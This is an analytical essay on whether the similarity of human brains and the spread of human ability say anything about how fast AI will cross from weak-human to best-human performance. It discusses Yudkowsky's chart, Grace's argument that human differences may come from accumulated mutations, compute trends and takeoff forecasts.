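# Whether differences in human ability can serve as evidence about how hard AI progress will be

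## The question and the terms it needs

Human brains are very alike. Everyone has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any two human brains look nearly identical when compared with a chimpanzee's. Yet people's abilities vary enormously. One person cannot follow school algebra, while another founds a branch of mathematics. Pace (2019), in *Why so much variance in human intelligence*, recalled trying to teach people calculus. Sometimes he succeeded, and sometimes he could not get as far as basic fractions. He wondered why people with "pretty similar genetic code" differ so much.

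That puzzle matters to people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose a machine does some kind of mental work about as well as a weak human. If the weak human and the best human have nearly the same brain, the machine may need only a small improvement to match the best human, and engineers may manage it quickly. Or the similarity between the brains may be no guide to what engineers would have to do. More recently, some forecasters have also used human differences as a unit of measurement, describing a future AI system as a certain number of human-sized steps above the best living researcher.

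### Three distances

Two minds can be close together or far apart in at least three ways, and the debate often runs them together.

Performance distance is how far apart two minds are in what they can do, on some stated scale. The scale has to be stated because no universal one exists. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, acknowledges in *The range of human intelligence* that IQ is one measure of cognitive performance and a chess rating is a narrower one, but neither makes sense across all possible minds. The project uses "performance" to mean the rough spectrum that people have in mind when they rank a mouse below a human and imagine something superhuman above both. Performance also includes whatever practice has added. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* points out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen has played for hours a day since he was five, so his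 lead over a casual player reflects training as well as any difference in how fast the two learn.

Design distance is how much two minds differ in the way they are built. The idea comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called it "brain-design-distance" in *My Childhood Role Model*. He placed Einstein and a "village idiot" very close together by this measure, and both far from a chimpanzee.

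Development effort is the research, computation and time needed to move a machine from one level of ability to another. AI Impacts has no formal unit for this either. Instead, it compares the effort needed for different gains in ability, such as going from the level of a rock to that of a mouse, and from a mouse to a human.

An example from Katja Grace of AI Impacts shows how performance distance, design distance and development effort can differ. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace 2015) imagines a yard full of rocket cars that all look basically the same. Some of them reach a few hundred miles per hour, but one can barely crawl because its fuel tank is broken. The performance distance between a fast car and the broken one is huge, while the design distance is close to nil. The development effort depends on who is doing the work, even when two people start from about the same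 speed and want to reach the same speed. A mechanic who owns the broken car needs an afternoon, since nearly all the thinking that went into a fast rocket car is already in the car he has. An inventor who has just built a first vehicle from scratch, and got it up to two miles per hour, has something like two centuries to go, by Grace's estimate.

The human range means the span of performance on a task from the weakest ordinary adult to the best human. Including all humans would extend the range to zero on most tasks because, as AI Impacts notes, a comatose person fails at almost everything. That range would be too wide to be useful to a forecaster. The human range varies by task, and can be wide in chess and narrow in something else.

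### Two inferences

One inference goes from the likeness of human brains to a fast crossing of the human range. Laid out in steps, it runs like this:

1. The weakest and the best human thinkers have nearly the same brain, so the design distance between them is small.
2. A small design distance takes little development effort to cover.
3. So a machine that reaches the bottom of the human range will soon be past the top.

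This argument does not depend on performance distance. The gap between the two people may look vast to other people, but Yudkowsky treats that appearance as an illusion of perspective in his well-known chart, which places the village idiot and Einstein almost together. Grace states the conclusion most plainly, that AI would not spend years "employable but cognitively limited" on its way up, but rejects it because the smartest people may only be better-working copies of a shared design.

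The other inference starts from performance, so it could work even if the similarity of human brains is no evidence about engineering. A forecaster picks a gap between humans, such as the one between the median member of a profession and its best, and looks at how much extra computation or research AI systems have needed to cross gaps of that size in the past. The forecaster can then use that rate to convert a forecast of inputs, such as computation, into a forecast of how far AI will be above the best human, measured in these gaps. This works only if the rate stays steady and AI strengths are similar enough to human ones for a human gap to measure AI progress.

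How long machines would stay useful but below the best humans depends on both. During that period, firms could use them, outsiders could observe what they did, and the most able people could still find mistakes in their work. According to *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, people would have ample time to see powerful systems coming if AI moved slowly through the human range, but little warning if the range were narrow and machines passed through it soon after reaching the bottom. How far ability can go beyond the best human is a separate question, since a machine could take decades to cross the human range and still have enormous room to improve.

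### Units for human differences

Spread in a population is usually measured in standard deviations (SDs). One SD is roughly the typical distance of a member from the average. If an ability follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, then the number of SDs a person is above or below the average determines their percentile, which is the share of people below them.

Take someone two SDs above the average. On a normal curve about 97.7% of people score lower, which puts this person at roughly the 98th percentile. The remaining 2.3% score higher, and in a profession of two million that comes to some 45,000 people. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carries out this conversion for a field of that size in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, with generous rounding:

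| SDs above the median | Percentile | Rank in a field of 2 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50th | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 84th | 300,000 |
| 2 | 98th | 50,000 |
| 3 | 99.9th | 2,700 |
| 4 | above 99.99th | 63 |
| 5 | off the scale | just above the best person |

Percentiles compress differences at the top of the range. The step from the median to one SD covers 34 percentile points, while the step from two SDs to three covers about two. Ranks expand those differences. Going from one SD to two divides a person's rank by about six, and going from three to four divides it by more than forty. Past five SDs, the field has nobody left to compare with, so Redwood Research imagines multiple Earths. Someone six SDs up would be the best in the field across 500 of them. At that point the unit depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, since no such person need ever have existed.

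An SD is also not a ratio of ability. Test makers set the average IQ at 100 and one SD at 15 points, but this does not mean that a person one SD above average is 15% more intelligent. A commenter on Pace's post pointed out that the makers chose 15 for convenience and could have chosen 900, which would not have made anybody ten times as intelligent. Running speed, by contrast, has a true zero and can be measured with a stopwatch. If the SD of top speed among cheetahs is 15% of the average, a cheetah one SD above average runs 15% faster than the average cheetah.

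The size of an SD also depends on the population. One SD among professional physicists is a different amount from one SD among all adults, and the two groups have different averages. Redwood Research acknowledges that it mixes populations by taking some of its estimates from exams such as the SAT and applying them within professions. It doubts that this changes the answer much compared with its other sources of error.

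Games offer another kind of scale, the Elo rating, which is computed from players' results against each other. In the standard formula, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the rating gap in points, a win counts as one and a draw as a half. A gap of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. AI Impacts puts the human range in chess at about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for a world champion, which is ten such gaps. Elo ratings alone don't show how many people play at each level, so converting a rating gap into SDs requires information about the population of players.

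### Units for machine progress

The basic quantity on the machine side is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It grows so fast that forecasters count it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A hundredfold increase is two OOMs.

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for the fact that better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. The *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines it as the physical computation that a given level of performance would have required if algorithms had not improved. So a new method that reaches the old result with half the operations doubles effective compute for the same amount of physical computation.

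In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the growth in effective compute from 2014 to 2023. They fitted a statistical model to over 200 evaluations of language models and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. Extrapolated over the nine years, this means better algorithms reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so effective compute grew by a factor of about 22 billion. That is a little over ten OOMs, six of them from physical compute. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive, and they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

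Effective compute is less precisely known than these figures suggest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into a single scale of model ability, estimates faster algorithmic gains than earlier work, though the results are broadly consistent. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of software progress in training that range from about 1.1 times to 300 times a year. Progress is hard to measure partly because some inventions save more compute the larger the training run. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two such inventions may account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. In such a case, the measured rate depends on which old model is used as the baseline, and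 the same history can look like endless progress or no progress depending on that choice.

These units allow a numerical exchange rate between machine inputs and human differences. Redwood Research guesses at about 1.2 SDs of ability per OOM of effective compute, with "huge error bars". *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* gives a steeper rate of about three SDs per OOM, with human IQ from three SDs below average to three above spanning close to two OOMs. Redwood Research also estimates that effective compute has been growing by about 1.2 OOMs a year. At that pace, a machine would cover six SDs in a little over four years at the lower rate and about twenty months at the higher one. This arithmetic is rough, and the two rates are not strictly comparable. Redwood Research's rate refers to people within a profession, while the steeper one refers to IQ. Redwood Research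 also assumes that each OOM allows three times as many copies of the AI, running 1.25 times as fast.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It overlaps with the crossing of the human range but continues after that crossing ends at the level of the best human. Forecasters disagree about when takeoff starts and ends. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, starts it when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends it at 100%. His best guess was that going from 20% to 100% requires four orders of magnitude more effective compute, and the median run of his model took three years to get there.

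The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a later starting point and a more advanced end point. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates the time from an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project to "artificial superintelligence". The group defines this as an AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gives a 30% chance that the transition takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three.

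## The argument that machines will cross the human range quickly

The case for a fast crossing grew out of a chart that Yudkowsky used to draw in lectures. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* describes two versions. The first is a line from the village idiot to Einstein, which is roughly how intelligence looks in everyday life. The second adds a mouse and a chimpanzee, and places the village idiot and Einstein side by side. All four are towards the left, and the line continues to the right, beyond any human.

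At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected to the drawing and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, because he reserved that end of the line for things like a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet. He thought Hofstadter and others were treating the best human as close to the best possible mind.

The essay is about how much room there is above Einstein. Yudkowsky makes no forecast in it of how long an AI would take to get from the village idiot to Einstein, and the chart alone doesn't supply one. A forecast needs further premises, which he and others gave in other places. They fill out the three-step inference from similar brains as follows:

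1. All human brains share one design, and people differ only in small adjustments to it.
2. The time and genetic change separating one person from another are tiny beside those separating people from apes.
3. The gap between a weak thinker and a genius looks wide to humans only because they compare themselves with other humans.
4. The effort engineers need to get from one level of mind to another roughly follows how much the two designs differ, or how long evolution took to get from one to the other.
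5. So once a machine thinks as well as a weak human, a little more development effort will take it past the best one.

### Why people share their complex machinery

One argument for the claim that people differ only in small adjustments is theoretical and does not depend on studying brains. Yudkowsky (2006) gives it in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a book on global catastrophes, and credits it to the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides.

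Sexual reproduction gives each child a new mixture of its parents' genes. Suppose that an adaptation has ten necessary parts, each needing its own gene, and that half the population carries each gene, independently of the others. The chance that one individual has all ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Almost nobody has the working adaptation, so natural selection can hardly favour it. If 90% of the population carried each gene, only about 35% would have the full set. At 99% each, about 90% would. A ten-part adaptation is therefore reliable only in a species where each of the ten genes is nearly universal.

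Complex machinery can still evolve, but only one step at a time, as *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes. A gene A spreads because it is useful alone. Once A is common, a gene B that helps only carriers of A can spread too, and then a gene C that needs both. Later a new version of A appears that depends on B and C, and then removing any of the three breaks the machine. By that time, though, practically everyone has all three. The remaining variation between individuals is in newer changes that don't depend on each other. In the 2006 chapter's example, one robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings.

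This means that Einstein can't have had a mental organ that his neighbours lacked if building it took dozens of cooperating genes. He had the same organs with somewhat different settings. The argument limits the ways two people's brains can differ, but a small change of settings could still make an enormous difference to what a brain can do.

The argument also applies, awkwardly, to chimpanzees. Yudkowsky acknowledges in the 2013 report that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, with a larger prefrontal cortex and any number of small neural changes. He attributes this to the same need for sequence, since only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species. But the 2008 essay argues that Einstein and the village idiot are alike by listing parts they share, such as a cerebellum, and a chimpanzee has all of those parts too. The list therefore can't show that the two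 humans are much closer to each other than to the chimpanzee. The evidence for that has to come from how much change has built up, which is why the argument needs its second premise.

The mathematics of selection gives an idea of how fast beneficial mutations spread. A new mutation that raises its carriers' reproductive success by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. If it does, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. For an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, that is a 6% chance and 875 generations, or about 22,000 years at 25 years a generation. Changes that depend on each other have to spread one after another, because each needs the previous one to be common first. The ancestors of humans and those of chimpanzees went through separate series of such changes for millions of years. Two people alive today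 have almost no separate series of changes in their ancestry, since their genes come from largely the same pool.

### Why the range might look wider than it is

Yudkowsky argues that although people are much alike, their abilities look very different to us because humans evolved to deal with other humans, so we take whatever everyone has for granted and notice the rest. For example, an anthropologist would not be excited to find that a newly discovered tribe tells stories, because people everywhere do.

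In the 2006 chapter Yudkowsky applies this to intelligence testing. Psychologists find that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they summarise the pattern in a single factor called g. He accepts the finding but thinks it misleads people about AI, because g comes entirely from comparisons between humans. He compares the differences between humans to a few millimetres of height among giants. Humans can do things no lizard can because they have general intelligence, the capacity to handle a wide range of tasks that other species can't handle at all. Every healthy human has it, and professors and chief executives both depend on it. He concludes that, on a scale that starts with the amoeba, everyone from the village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot.

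Yudkowsky has also used a thought experiment to explain why the range of human ability looks so wide to humans. A virus kills so many of the cleverest people that the whole distribution of intelligence shifts down by one SD. The next generation would still have physicists, but some of them would be people who would have managed a fast-food restaurant in the old world. Teachers would now think of them as bright from an early age, and universities would train them. Society educates people very differently depending on how they rank against others, so a modest difference in ability can become a vast difference in achievement.

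Yudkowsky's argument about human bias is a good reason to distrust the impression that Einstein is far above ordinary people. But it doesn't measure the distance between them, since no common scale covers amoebas, chimpanzees and physicists. Someone who thinks the human range is wide can accept everything Yudkowsky says about bias and still ask how he knows the differences are tiny.

### From design distance to development effort

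The first three premises concern biology. The fourth, that engineering effort roughly follows difference in design or the time evolution needed to produce it, connects them to AI. Without it, two brains could be very similar and engineers might still need fifty years to get from one level of ability to the other.

Yudkowsky's most careful defence of a step like this one is in the 2013 report. He argues that natural selection is a poor design process because it has no foresight and can't produce a design whose intermediate stages are useless. This is why freely rotating wheels have almost never evolved, although they are efficient and human engineers use them widely. So he expects each stage of building a mind to be no harder for engineers than it was for evolution. Evolution's advantage is that it started hundreds of millions of years earlier.

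He then imagines that engineers take eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, an extinct relative of modern humans. He would be astonished if they needed another ninety years to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*. Evolution took about 1.8 million years to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans, far less time than it took to produce *Homo erectus* from scratch. Engineers who had already matched nearly all of evolution's progress would have to get stuck on the last and shortest part. He compares human intelligence to icing on a cake of chimpanzee intelligence, and finds it hard to believe that anyone could bake so much cake and then fail at the icing.

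Yudkowsky himself raises the obvious objection that engineering could be easier than evolution at every stage without being easier by the same amount. Engineers might find everything up to *Homo erectus* vastly easier than evolution did, and the rest only slightly easier, in which case both stretches could take eighty years or so. He agrees that this is possible but thinks it improbable, because a specific irregularity deserves a low probability when no observation points to it. That is a reasonable way to set a starting estimate, but it means the premise that engineering's advantage is similar at every stage rests on a lack of contrary evidence. A record of machines stalling within the human range would count directly against that premise.

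Evolutionary time might also mislead because observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so a step that took incredible luck could look easy in hindsight. Yudkowsky answers with a result from the economist Robin Hanson, which he illustrates with lockpickers. Suppose a crowd of them each have five hours to open five locks, and every lock takes more than five hours on average, some ten and some a hundred. The few lucky enough to open all five will have spent about as long on a hundred-hour lock as on a ten-hour one, so we can't tell from their times which lock was harder. But each very hard step should still take up a sizeable share of the total time. The few million years between early human ancestors and modern humans are too small a share of life's history to plausibly contain such a step, so on this reasoning the last stretch really was fairly easy for evolution.

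This defence does not establish the conclusion about individuals, because Yudkowsky is comparing species. The natural extension is that if the difference between *Homo erectus* and modern humans is icing, the difference between two modern humans must be a very thin layer of it. But selection improved on *Homo erectus* over a long period, and the time taken is some evidence of how hard the improvement was. There is no comparable period for individuals, because selection never started with the village idiot and worked its way up to Einstein. The small difference between their brains could have arisen in ways that have little to do with improving a design, which is the possibility behind Grace's broken rocket car.

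The other gap concerns the machine's design. Yudkowsky imagines receiving a message from the future that engineers had needed as long for the second stretch as for the first. He would be shocked, then guess that they had matched *Homo erectus* at most tasks without building anything remotely like one, much as chess programs beat people by methods that don't carry over to other human abilities. So his astonishment applies to an AI with something like a brain's design. An AI can score like a weak human on a test without being one small adjustment away from a strong human. That possibility was part of the 2025 dispute over whether language models had refuted the chart.

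### How fast is "quickly"?

Beside a version of the same chart in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explicitly concluded that building a machine as smart as the village idiot would almost certainly be harder, and take longer, than improving that machine until it was much smarter than any human.

Here Bostrom compares one stretch of work with another and gives no dates. If the first stretch took seventy years, the second could take thirty and his claim would still be true.

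*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Alexander 2017) illustrates a much bolder version of the argument by putting dates on the chart. A forecaster who spaces the levels evenly might expect AI to reach the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. If the gap between the average person and Einstein is instead tiny, AI might still reach the mouse in 2020 and the chimpanzee in 2030, but then match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein as early as 2 January. Alexander found the argument very convincing at first, but changed his mind after looking at how slowly machines had improved at games.

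The one-day figure doesn't follow from the premises, and Alexander offers it only as a possibility the argument doesn't rule out. To estimate the time, a forecaster has to know how long the earlier stretch took and what fraction of that effort the human range requires. The similarity of human brains suggests the fraction is small but doesn't show whether it's a third or a thousandth.

### A narrow range of performance is a separate claim

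Summarising the case, Alexander wrote that the difference between an average person and Einstein is trivial by any objective measure, and listed evolutionary work, number of neurons, brain structure and performance on various tasks. Only the last measures distance in performance, and it doesn't have to agree with the others. AI Impacts distinguishes two claims, noting that people sometimes argue only that humans occupy a narrow band of performance, and sometimes also that AI will need little development effort to cross it.

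The argument therefore doesn't need its third premise. Even if Einstein can solve thousands of times more problems than the village idiot, the machine will cross the range quickly if engineers can easily find the small adjustments that separate the two brains. The large gap in ability would make the crossing more dramatic, since a small engineering advance would turn a mediocre assistant into the best scientist alive.

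The range could also be narrow and the crossing slow, if each further gain in ability near the top of the human range took engineers much more work than the one before. Yudkowsky has accepted that a chart of the effort needed to design a mind is conceptually different from a chart of what the mind can accomplish, though he doubts that the two would look as different as his critics suppose. He finds it less obvious that Einstein and the village idiot would be close together on the chart of accomplishment.

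Performance starts to matter when a forecaster assumes that machines gain ability at a steady rate. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), also by Alexander, explains a slow takeoff with an invented scale that puts rats at 10, chimpanzees at 30, the village idiot at 60, an average human at 100 and Einstein at 200. The village idiot is 30 points above the chimpanzee and 140 below Einstein, so a machine gaining the same number of points every year would take more than four times as long to cross the human range as it took to get from the chimpanzee to the village idiot. The chart would give nearly the opposite result at the same steady rate. Both sets of spacings are guesses, so a speed inferred from either one mostly reflects the guess.

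### Fast progress from self-improvement

Yudkowsky has another reason to expect rapid progress, which doesn't depend on how similar human brains are. The 2013 report is mainly about what happens when an AI becomes good enough to improve AI. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, and the reaction grows if k is above one. For AI, k stands for how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

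The speed of growth depends on the delay between steps as well as on k. The first man-made reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons came out late. With the same k and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI would benefit from each improvement almost at once if it could rewrite its own software or move onto existing computers, but not if it had to wait for new chip factories.

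Yudkowsky sees no reason why building better minds should suddenly become much harder just above the human level. Humans are poor at many kinds of thinking (most can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads), so he doubts that evolution stopped near any natural limit. His median guess in 2013 was that self-improvement would take off well before an AI could match a large, sped-up team of copies of John von Neumann, the mathematician he uses as his example of the top of the human range.

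If AI systems do much of the work of AI development, machines could cross the human range quickly even if doing so takes a great deal of effort. A forecaster who expects this needs evidence about how well AI systems can do AI research, and wouldn't have to change the forecast if they were wrong about the gap in ability between Einstein and the village idiot.

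## The objection that human differences may come from damage, not design

The argument for a fast crossing treats a genius's brain as a slightly improved version of an ordinary one. If that is right, a small change turns a village idiot into an Einstein, and engineers who have matched the village idiot could look for a similar change. Grace objected in 2015 that the smartest humans "need not be better-designed" and could instead be better instances of a design that everyone shares. People would then differ mainly in how many faults their copies of it have, and Einstein's advantage would be having fewer.

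Repairing a finished brain could be easy even if inventing a better one would take centuries, so gaps in human ability that come from faults are poor evidence about how hard invention is.

### What the rocket cars and the dead brain prove

The slow car in Grace's yard can be repaired in an afternoon because it already contains nearly all the design work that went into the fast ones. The analogy shows that the effort of getting from one speed to another depends on what is already inside the vehicle, which can't be worked out from the two speeds and the fact that the cars look the same. A developer whose AI performs like a weak human is like the inventor whose first vehicle is slow, unless that AI contains an unused design for something much better.

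The car analogy doesn't prove that human differences come from faults. It also oversimplifies the case, since a single broken fuel tank explains the whole difference in speed between the cars, while two ordinary people differ in many small ways. AI Impacts offers a closer comparison with runners, whose bodies are nearly identical in design even though the worst are much slower than the best.

A blunter analogy compares a living person's brain with a dead person's, which can closely resemble it. AI passed the level of a dead human years ago, since a dead human can't do anything, but this was no sign that it was about to pass living ones. It should have been a sign if small differences in design always took little effort to cover. The dead brain is therefore a counterexample to that step of the fast-crossing argument, at least as a general rule. A defender could restrict the rule to brains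 that work, but would then have to explain why it covers faults that make a brain worse but not faults that stop it altogether.

A commenter on Grace's post objected that dead brains have no electrical impulses moving through them, which is the most important difference from live ones. Grace agreed, and replied that she meant only that similar surface structure isn't enough. Intelligent and unintelligent brains must also differ in important ways that aren't evident in their structure. This seems right, and it is another weakness in Yudkowsky's list of the parts that all humans share.

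The same commenter wondered whether computers might quickly become better instances of their own design. Grace answered that a broken object is easy to improve only because someone already has the good design, whereas the most advanced AI is by definition the best that anyone has designed. It would be strange for a field that receives a lot of effort to have an excellent design but only broken, easily fixed copies of it. Her answer is more convincing for obvious faults than for hidden ones. A bug in the training software could hold back a good design for months, and correcting it might then move the model through much of the human range at once. For this to happen regularly, though, developers would have to keep making large mistakes that are easy to correct.

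### How harmful mutations accumulate

Besides the analogies, Grace gives an evolutionary reason to expect faults in everybody. Each child is born with some mutations that neither parent had. In *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance*, Matheson, Hernández and colleagues (2025) estimate that there are around a hundred of these, and that two to ten of them are deleterious, meaning they make the organism work worse.

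Natural selection removes harmful mutations because the people who carry them leave slightly fewer descendants. It takes time, though, and new mutations arrive in every generation. The stock behaves like the water in a bath with the tap running and the plug out. The water rises until it drains as fast as it comes in, and then it stays at that level. Geneticists call the corresponding level for harmful mutations the mutation–selection balance. It follows from a short calculation:

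1. Let U be the number of new harmful mutations per person. In a population of N people, N × U of them arrive each generation.
2. People have two copies of most genes, and someone with a rare harmful mutation usually has one bad copy and one good one. Let s be the fraction of reproductive success that two bad copies would cost, and h the share of that cost that one bad copy imposes. A carrier then leaves a fraction hs fewer descendants. If hs is 0.01, that is 1% fewer.
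3. Suppose the average person carries n harmful mutations. The population carries N × n, and selection removes about N × n × hs of them each generation.
4. The stock stops changing when arrivals equal removals, so N × U = N × n × hs, and n = U/(hs).

The University of Utah biology lecture *Genetic load* (2024) applies the same reasoning to one gene. If u is the chance that a copy of the gene mutates, the harmful version settles at a frequency q where qhs roughly equals u. Adding up the two copies of every gene gives the formula for the whole person.

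The number of mutations varies from person to person because chance determines which ones a child inherits. If the mutations are rare and inherited independently, the number per person follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance (the square of the SD) equals its mean. The mean is U/(hs), so the SD is the square root of U/(hs).

To see what this could mean for ability, suppose U = 1 and hs = 0.01. The average person then carries 100 harmful mutations, with an SD of 10, so about two thirds of people carry between 90 and 110. If each mutation lowered a person's IQ by one point, mutations alone would produce an SD of 10 IQ points, compared with the actual SD of 15. The variances of independent causes add up, so damage on this scale would account for 100/225, or 44%, of the variance in IQ, and upbringing and other causes would account for the rest. These numbers are for illustration, and the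 effect of one IQ point per mutation is invented.

In the toy population, someone two SDs above average carries 80 mutations and someone two SDs below carries 120. The cleverer person is 40 points ahead but has no part that the other lacks, so the gap arose without anyone having to discover an improvement.

The formula has no term for how hard it is to design a better brain. Engineers might be able to double human intelligence by altering a single protein, or any improvement might take them a thousand years. If U, hs and how much each mutation reduces ability are the same in both cases, damage produces the same spread of ability. So Grace concludes that we cannot infer from the spectrum of human ability how hard it is to improve intelligence by design.

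AI Impacts adds a reason to expect at least some spread in intelligence. If new mutations keep making people worse at thinking, selection for intelligence must be removing them, or thinking would get steadily worse. Selection can remove these mutations only if people with more of them do noticeably worse, so a population that resists this decay must contain differences in intelligence that affect how people live.

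### How realistic the toy numbers are

The toy case uses ordinary values for this kind of calculation. A figure in an evolution textbook from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press uses U = 2 and s = 0.01, where s is the reduction in an average person's fitness from one more mutation. These values give a mean of 200 mutations.

Estimates for real people depend on which mutations researchers count. *Fitness Consequences of Advanced Ancestral Age over Three Generations in Humans* multiplies the mutation rate by the amount of protein-coding DNA to get 0.54 protein-changing mutations per person, and the estimates it collects suggest that one copy lowers fitness by roughly 3% to 6% on average. Matheson and colleagues consider the whole genome. Their lower estimate, which they regard as conservative, is about two harmful mutations per person. They multiply 6 billion letters of DNA by the 55% that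 isn't mostly inactive debris, the 5.7% of changes there that selection seems to have weeded out, and a mutation rate of 1.1 per hundred million letters. They take one copy to lower fitness by 0.9% on average.

Dividing U by the cost in each case gives these results:

| Case | U | Cost of one copy | Average number carried | SD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toy case | 1 | 1% | 100 | 10 |
| Textbook figure | 2 | 1% | 200 | 14 |
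| Protein-changing mutations only | 0.54 | 3–6% | 9–18 | 3–4 |
| Whole genome | 2–10 | 0.9% | 220–1,100 | 15–33 |

The table uses averages, but most harmful mutations do far less harm than the average one, and mild mutations last longer before selection removes them. Each person therefore probably carries more harmful mutations than the table's estimate, and many of the extra ones have very little effect.

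The spread in reproductive success is easier to estimate than the number of mutations. Its variance is about U × hs, where hs is the average reduction in reproductive success per mutation, even if some mutations do more harm than others. If hs is 0.9%, the SD is about 13% for U = 2 and 30% for U = 10. Matheson and colleagues also simulated populations in which neighbouring mutations tend to be inherited together, and found somewhat larger differences. In these simulations, two people one SD apart differed in reproductive success by 15% to 40% under the conditions in which humans evolved. The simulations leave out interactions between mutations, which could make the spread larger or smaller.

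So there is good reason to think that people carry many harmful mutations and that some carry noticeably more than others. But all these figures are about survival and reproduction, and a mutation that weakens the immune system can lower both without affecting how well someone thinks. Estimating what fraction of the damage affects intelligence requires genetic studies of intelligence itself, because it can't be calculated from formulas for mutation–selection balance.

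### How much wide variation can favour easy improvement

Grace writes that we can still infer something from human variation if we allow for several possible causes, but how far it should change our minds depends on how likely it was that damage alone would produce significant variation.

Suppose we use the wide variation in human ability as evidence about whether improving on a weak human mind is easy or hard for engineers. Let d be the probability that damage alone would produce wide variation, and assume for now that d is the same under both hypotheses. The probability of seeing wide variation is then at least d if improvement is hard, and at most 1 if it is easy. By Bayes' rule, the observation multiplies the odds in favour of "easy" by the ratio of the second probability to the first, which is at most 1/d.

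A forecaster who starts with even odds on "easy" can reach at most 1.25 to 1, or 56%, if d = 0.8, and at most 2 to 1, or 67%, if d = 0.5. Reaching 91% would require a d of about 0.1. A forecaster who starts at 20% can reach at most 33% if d = 0.5.

These figures are upper limits. They are correct only if wide variation in ability is certain when improvement is easy, and can come only from damage when improvement is hard. Differences in schooling and practice could also produce wide variation when improvement is hard. Accounting for them makes the observed variation less surprising in that case, which lowers the limits further.

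Yudkowsky argues that sexual reproduction leads people to share the same complex machinery. His argument applies whether that machinery would be easy or hard for engineers to improve, so the similarity of human brains isn't evidence for either hypothesis.

How much the limit matters depends on d. Grace gives no number for it, saying only that, without learning more, "this probability shouldn't be very low". The toy case somewhat supports her, because ordinary values of U and hs produced a large spread when each mutation lowered IQ by a point. Someone who thinks d is low has to argue that few mutations affect thinking, or that selection removes the ones that do before they become common.

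Evidence about what causes variation could justify a stronger conclusion than variation alone. AI Impacts gives two examples. If human intelligence were improving rapidly because of new changes to the brain's architecture, such changes would not seem too difficult to discover. If people became substantially smarter by spending more energy on thinking, that would suggest that scaling up a mind makes a large difference to its performance. Grace (2015) left room for such findings in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, writing that the argument for a short step from normal human to Einstein "does not work in a straightforward way", but that a more nuanced assessment of the evidence might work.

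The limit also doesn't affect Yudkowsky's comparison between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. Selection produced that difference over 1.8 million years, so the difference can't be mainly faults.

### The gap between a mouse and a human

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander considers whether the mutation argument could explain why machines had improved so slowly at games. He usually likes explanations of this kind but worries that this one leaves too much out. Whatever makes people differ, the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems to him immeasurably greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein. A machine that has already progressed from the mouse's level to the average person's should therefore reach Einstein's with little further difficulty.

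The complaint is fair if the mutation argument is meant to explain slow progress, because damage can account for differences between people without making those differences large compared with the gap between people and mice. But Grace argues only that similar brains are not good evidence that AI will cross the human range quickly. This can be true even if the crossing turns out to be quick for some other reason. Predicting a slow crossing requires a further premise about how much development effort crossing the range takes.

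Alexander then suggests such a premise, that the best humans may be so far above every other animal that a person can be much worse than Einstein and still far better than a chimpanzee. He invents a scale much like the one in his *Superintelligence FAQ*, this time with chimpanzees at 20, the village idiot at 50 and Einstein at 200. A machine improving at a steady rate would again spend most of its climb between the village idiot and Einstein. Mutations explain how people with the same design could be spread over such a wide range, but not why Einstein should be at 200 instead of 60, and the machine takes so long to get from the village idiot to Einstein because his score is that high.

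A commenter under Grace's post argued that even the step up from other mammals is small. The commenter guessed that selection for intelligence was never very strong between the first mammals and the first humans. If so, human thinking can't differ much from what mammals do in general, and an AI that could see as well as a mammal would then be most of the way to superhuman. The commenter also guessed that at least one in 10,000 chimpanzees could match a human with an IQ of 70 on a test of abstract patterns.

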